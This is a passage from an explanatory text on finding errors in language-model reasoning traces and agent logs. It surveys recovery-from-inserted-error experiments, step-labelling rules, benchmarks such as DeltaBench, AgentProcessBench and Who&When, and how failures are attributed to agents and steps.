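The reverse experiment is to put an error into sound reasoning and measure whether the model recovers. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved, and on smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each model's own solution at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered the text there. Some changes added a wrong step or a false fact. Others added irrelevant text, added a correct step by another model, or paraphrased the reasoning so far. The model then continued from the altered text eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

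Most models recovered from most changes. In one comparison, where the changes came 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B passed the test in 99.3% of cases and a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed in 65.3%. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after up to five wrong steps, with room to reason between those steps.

These results support distinguishing a false step from a fall in step value. When a model recovers from an inserted error in five of eight continuations, the usual hard rollout rule still labels the prefix containing the error "correct."

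However, the experiment probably overstates how well models recover from their own mistakes. It used only problems that every model could solve, whereas Subhnil and colleagues studied solutions that had already failed. Models may also reject another model's error more easily than their own. And some of the inserted steps may not be wrong. One problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. In the printed example of a wrong step, the new number equals 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original. Both claims are true and lead to the answer, 64.

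Recovery also takes extra tokens. After a wrong step, the remaining reasoning was typically 9% to 32% longer. The exception, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step from another model, so the error did not cause the increase.

Models often expressed doubt soon after a change, for example by writing "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Such a remark could help a localiser find an error, but it can also follow a correct step. In one example, a model questioned another model's correct step, checked it and accepted it.

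The paraphrases lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although they introduced no false step. They contained fewer expressions of doubt than the original text, and models continued in the same confident style, often with much shorter reasoning. In these experiments, a change in wording could lower accuracy more than a false step did, so a fall in accuracy after an edit does not show that the edited text is false.

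## Long reasoning traces and tool-using agents

Reasoning models often write a false step, detect it and still reach the right answer. Most of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested did this. A reasoning trace can run to hundreds of steps, many of them abandoned attempts and corrections. The first error in such a trace may be unrelated to a wrong final answer, so explaining the failure can require finding a different step.

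### Repaired, unrepaired and decisive errors

Suppose a model makes several errors in the jacket problem but corrects only one.

| Step | The model's trace | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of 80 is 25, so the discount is $25. | False, repaired in step 2 |
| 2 | Wait, 25% of 80 is 20. The discount is $20. | True |
| 3 | So the shop takes off one fifth of the price. | False, never repaired, never used |
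| 4 | 80 + 20 = 100, so the reduced price is $100. | False, leads to the wrong answer |
| 5 | The tax is $8. | Relies on step 4 |
| 6 | The total is $108. | Relies on steps 4 and 5 |

The first error is at step 1, the first error that the model never repairs is at step 3, and the decisive error is at step 4. Changing step 4 to 80 − 20 = 60 and recomputing the later steps from it would give a total of $64.80. Correcting only step 1 or only step 3 would leave the total at $108.

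In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formally define an error as decisive if the failure becomes a success when they keep the earlier steps, replace the error with a correct action and adjust the later steps. If there are several decisive errors, they choose the earliest. However, they say that the later steps are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would allow someone who corrects step 1 to correct the addition at step 4 as well. Any error would then be decisive, so the earliest decisive error would always be the first error. The definition selects step 4 only if the later steps change no more than the correction requires.

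*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. In the jacket trace, this could be step 6, because at step 5 the model could still go back and correct the addition. This definition is close to what hard rollout labels measure.

### Labelling steps after a correction

Prefix labels can't record a repair, because a prefix that contains a false step stays wrong however the solution continues. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, label individual steps by two rules:

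- **Error propagation:** a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or trying a new approach.
- **Error cessation:** a step is correct if it corrects the earlier error or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

These rules label the six jacket steps wrong, correct, wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong. The labels record the recovery at step 2, but they don't distinguish the harmless error at step 3 from the decisive one at step 4.

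A model can also express doubt without correcting its error. In one trace from Yang and colleagues, a chord cuts off a 120-degree arc of a circle, and point C lies on that arc. The model gives the angle at C as 60 degrees, writes "Wait, no", repeats the argument and gets 60 again. The correct angle is 120 degrees. A labeller that treated every "Wait, no" as a correction would mark the repeated error as correct.

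Yang and colleagues tested three published PRMs on two sets of solutions with right answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model later corrected. The table gives the share of solutions that each PRM accepted as correct.

| PRM | No errors | Repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 79% | 27% |

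They see the lower acceptance rates as a weakness, but the solutions in the second set contain false steps, so a PRM that follows the first-error rule should flag them. Whether a rejection is a mistake depends on whether the user wants to find false steps or pick solutions with correct answers.

Yang and colleagues created training labels by having a reasoning model apply their two rules to each step. For comparison, they also labelled about a million steps using eight rollouts per step, which took around 23,000 GPU hours. They then trained one PRM on each kind of label, using the same solutions. When choosing among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the PRM trained on the reasoning model's labels picked a correct answer 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on rollout labels. With solutions by a Llama model, the figures were 51.8% and 43.6%.

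The rollout labels also depended on the completer. Two completers gave the same label to only 79% of the steps in 1,000 solutions, and they agreed less often on longer solutions. When they disagreed, one of them had to be wrong, so their average error rate was at least 10.5%.

Labels after the first error improved the PRM only slightly. When Yang and colleagues cut the training solutions off at the first error, the PRM's picks were right 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.2% when it also learned from later steps. Adding more truncated solutions to make up for the lost labels eliminated this difference. The later labels therefore seem useful mainly because they provide more training data from each solution.

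The method needs a strong judge. People who reviewed the judges' verdicts and reasons accepted 96.3% of o1's but only 66.8% of GPT-4o's. o1 also helped label the steps on which Yang and colleagues tested their PRM. The PRM was the best at judging individual steps, with an F1 of 0.828 against 0.768 for the next best, but this lead may partly reflect a standard it shares with o1.

### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a benchmark for testing localisers on long traces. It contains 1,236 traces by three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens. Labelling every line would have been slow, so GPT-4 grouped the lines into sections that each cover one subtask, about 16 per trace. Annotators then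 recorded whether each section was correct, whether it was useful and whether it contained reflection, where the model reconsidered its earlier work.

He and colleagues judged about 68% of the reflections useless because they did not lead to the right answer. However, the researchers had used automated checks to select traces that probably contained errors, so reflection may succeed more often in ordinary traces.

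The localisers had to find every section with an error, not just the first. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8 out of 100, ahead of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (28.4) and o1-preview (27.0). These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The judges did worse on longer traces, while the PRMs, which scored one section at a time, were more stable but generally weaker. The best PRM had an F1 of only 29.2, but the section it scored lowest contained an error in 49% of traces, so some of its weakness may come from the threshold for turning scores into verdicts.

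DeltaBench's labels leave out some errors that the model later corrected. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, therefore relabelled 13 of its traces sentence by sentence and included these errors. Of the 2,030 sentences, 1,171 contained a checkable claim. GPT-5 found an average of 66% of the errors with one prompt but only 4% with a prompt adapted from DeltaBench. The 4% is probably due more to a mismatch between the prompt and the sentence-level task than to an inability to find the errors.

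### Displaying how errors spread

Chen and colleagues also built ReasonDiag, a visual tool for inspecting long traces. It shows the steps as circles along a line, with suspected errors in red. Red arcs run forward from each error to the steps that depend on it, and grey arcs run back from expressions of doubt to the steps being doubted. Clicking a suspected error shows why the program flagged it. This could help a reader trace a visible error back to its origin, if the program has identified the errors and dependencies correctly.

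To find these, the program works in three stages:

1. A language model identifies which earlier sentences each claim relies on.
2. A fact-checking tool searches the web for evidence about factual claims.
3. Another program translates the reasoning into formal logic and checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

The program flags factual claims even when the evidence is missing or conflicting, and it flags conclusions that rely on unstated assumptions. On average, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. The red arcs from a false alarm look the same as those from a real error.

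Sixteen people used the tool to examine two traces. In the first, which had 97 steps, a mathematics student started from the final answer and followed the red path back to a subtraction error, where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. In the second, about a baseball player's statistics, a participant noticed that DeepSeek-R1 first gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established in later steps without new evidence.

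Participants rated the tool on a seven-point scale, giving it an average of 6.25 for locating wrong steps but 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. Some found the lines unreadable when one step affected many others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool helps more than reading the plain text. But they describe no comparison group that read only the text, so the ratings do not show that people found errors faster or more accurately with the tool.

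### AgentProcessBench

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking. Its log combines the model's messages with tool results and replies from users. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Fan, Ye and colleagues had five models attempt 200 tasks each, including web research and customer service. People then labelled all 8,509 of the agents' steps:

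- **+1:** the step is correct and makes progress.
- **0:** the step is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as opening a valid link that returns an error.
- **−1:** the step is wrong or harmful.

After an error, steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask. An omission can count as an error, as when an agent in one log accepts a customer's claim without using the tool that would have checked it.

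Two annotators labelled each log and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They could consult official solutions and labels from three language models as references. Another group relabelled 100 logs without the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the references caused little bias, though some bias could also explain why this agreement is lower than 89.1%.

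The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or its absence, in only 65.8% of logs. Fan and colleagues suggest that early mistakes are harder to identify than their consequences. As in Chi and Wang's tests, part of the gap between the two measures arises because one wrong verdict at or before the first error makes the whole log count as wrong. A judge that recognises an error late can still get credit for the later steps labelled −1.

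On the first-error measure, a judge also gets credit for flagging nothing in an error-free log. This may explain why Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly higher for first errors (37.5%) than for individual steps (35.3%). Judges tended to approve too many steps, and even the best ones struggled to recognise neutral steps, whose usefulness often becomes clear only later.

The share of correct steps is also a poor guide to how well an agent works. The smallest agent, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks, but a relatively high share of its steps were correct because it often gave up before making more mistakes. In logs of successful runs, 4% to 14% of steps were still labelled as errors (−1), depending on the source of the tasks.

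### Blaming an agent and a step

Some systems divide a task among several agents, so a developer may want to know which agent failed and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failures from 127 such systems in a dataset called Who&When. For each of 184 logs, three experts identified the agent responsible and the decisive step. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They resolved the uncertain labels through discussion.

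The researchers had GPT-4o look for the decisive step in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by checking one step at a time until it found an error, and by repeatedly picking which half of the log contained the error. The table gives averages over logs from automatically designed systems and from one designed by people, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
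|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the step was barely better than chance. On logs from automatically designed systems, all three methods did worse than chance when GPT-4o did not have the correct answer. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and in logs of 93 to 130 steps, all the methods found the exact step close to 0% of the time. Combining two methods helped on logs from the system that people had designed. GPT-4o first read the whole log to choose an agent, then checked only that agent's steps. This located 12.3% of the errors, compared with 7.9% when it checked every agent's steps.

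*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a judge can choose the wrong step but still blame the right agent, because an agent may act several times. A developer who wants to know which agent to improve may not need the exact step. Across the logs from the human-designed system, all three methods blamed the web-browsing agent most often, as the experts did. To rule out a tendency to blame the busiest agent, the researchers would have to compare how often each agent was blamed with how often it acted.

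### Judging a step with later steps in view

Later work reports higher scores on Agent Error Bench, a different collection of agent failures. The benchmark covers simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and questions that require web research and other tools (GAIA). The table, with results from *GPRM* (2026) by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, shows how often each method found the earliest error and how often it also identified the part of the agent that failed.

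| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | GAIA | Average | Average, step and part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 28% | 30% | 26% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| AgentDebug, using GPT-4.1 | 35% | 42% | 58% | 45.0% | 31.3% |
| GPRM, 4 billion parameters | 38% | 44% | 60% | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 46% | 51% | 67% | 54.0% | 39.0% |

The larger GPRM's three scores average 54.7%, slightly above the published 54.0%. These results are much better than GPT-4o's on Who&When, but the logs and the target differ, so the difference does not measure progress on the same task.

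Most PRMs judge a step from the problem and the text up to that step. GPRM (Global Perspective Process Reward Model) also reads the rest of the solution and its own verdicts on earlier steps. Its written critique covers whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is valid in itself and whether it serves the original task. In the first jacket solution, the final total of $108 could help GPRM detect the mistaken addition at step 2.

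On ProcessBench, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.3 after its first stage of training. It scored 56.3 without the later steps and 61.1 without its earlier verdicts. If the researchers removed the later steps only at test time, some of the drop to 56.3 may come from giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. The fully trained version scored 74.3, the same as GenPRM-7B, which does not read later steps. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues did not repeat the test without later steps on agent logs, so their results don't show how much reading later steps helped there.

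The paper argues that reading later steps keeps a PRM from flagging a step that looks wrong but turns out to be a useful detour. This makes sense for exploratory steps, but a false claim is still an error under the first-error rule. In the second training stage, the researchers took wrong steps from PRM800K, generated continuations and kept only those that ended in a wrong answer. The data for this stage therefore included no successful repairs, and GPRM might learn to treat a wrong final answer as evidence against an earlier step.

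Reading ahead is also less useful for preventing errors than for explaining them. When GPRM guided a search for mathematical solutions, the search had to generate a full continuation of each candidate step before GPRM could evaluate it, which increased token use by 72%. An agent about to send an email or delete a file would have to carry out the action to see its real consequences.

### What agent logs can and cannot show

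A complete log records which tool an agent used, what it entered and what came back, so it can show that the agent misread a result, repeated a failed action or broke a written rule. It is less informative about events outside the system. If a web search fails, the log may not show whether the information didn't exist or the agent missed it. The Who&When experts had to visit the websites themselves to find out, which would not work if a page had changed since the search.

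Failures with several causes are even harder to attribute. Suppose two agents may buy the jacket only if its total cost is at most $60. The first forgets the tax and reports a total of $60. The second is supposed to check the total before paying but doesn't, and pays $64.80. Correcting either error would have prevented the purchase, so both are decisive. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent is responsible because it acted earlier, even though the second had the last chance to stop the purchase.

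Now suppose the price is within the limit, but one agent orders the wrong size and the other enters an old address. The order would still fail if only one of these errors were corrected, so neither is decisive.

Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, which the log doesn't show. The Who&When labels are the experts' judgements of this. A more direct test would return the system to the state just before the suspected error, correct the step and let the agents continue. Researchers can do this in a simulation that they can reset, but they can't unsend an email or restore a live website to an earlier state.

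One successful rerun would not be enough evidence, because agents behave differently each time. As in the repair experiments, researchers would need control reruns from the same point without the correction. If 6 of 10 corrected reruns succeeded and 2 of 10 uncorrected ones did, the difference of 40 percentage points would have a standard error of about 20 points. Testing every step of a 130-step log with ten reruns of each kind would take 2,600 runs.
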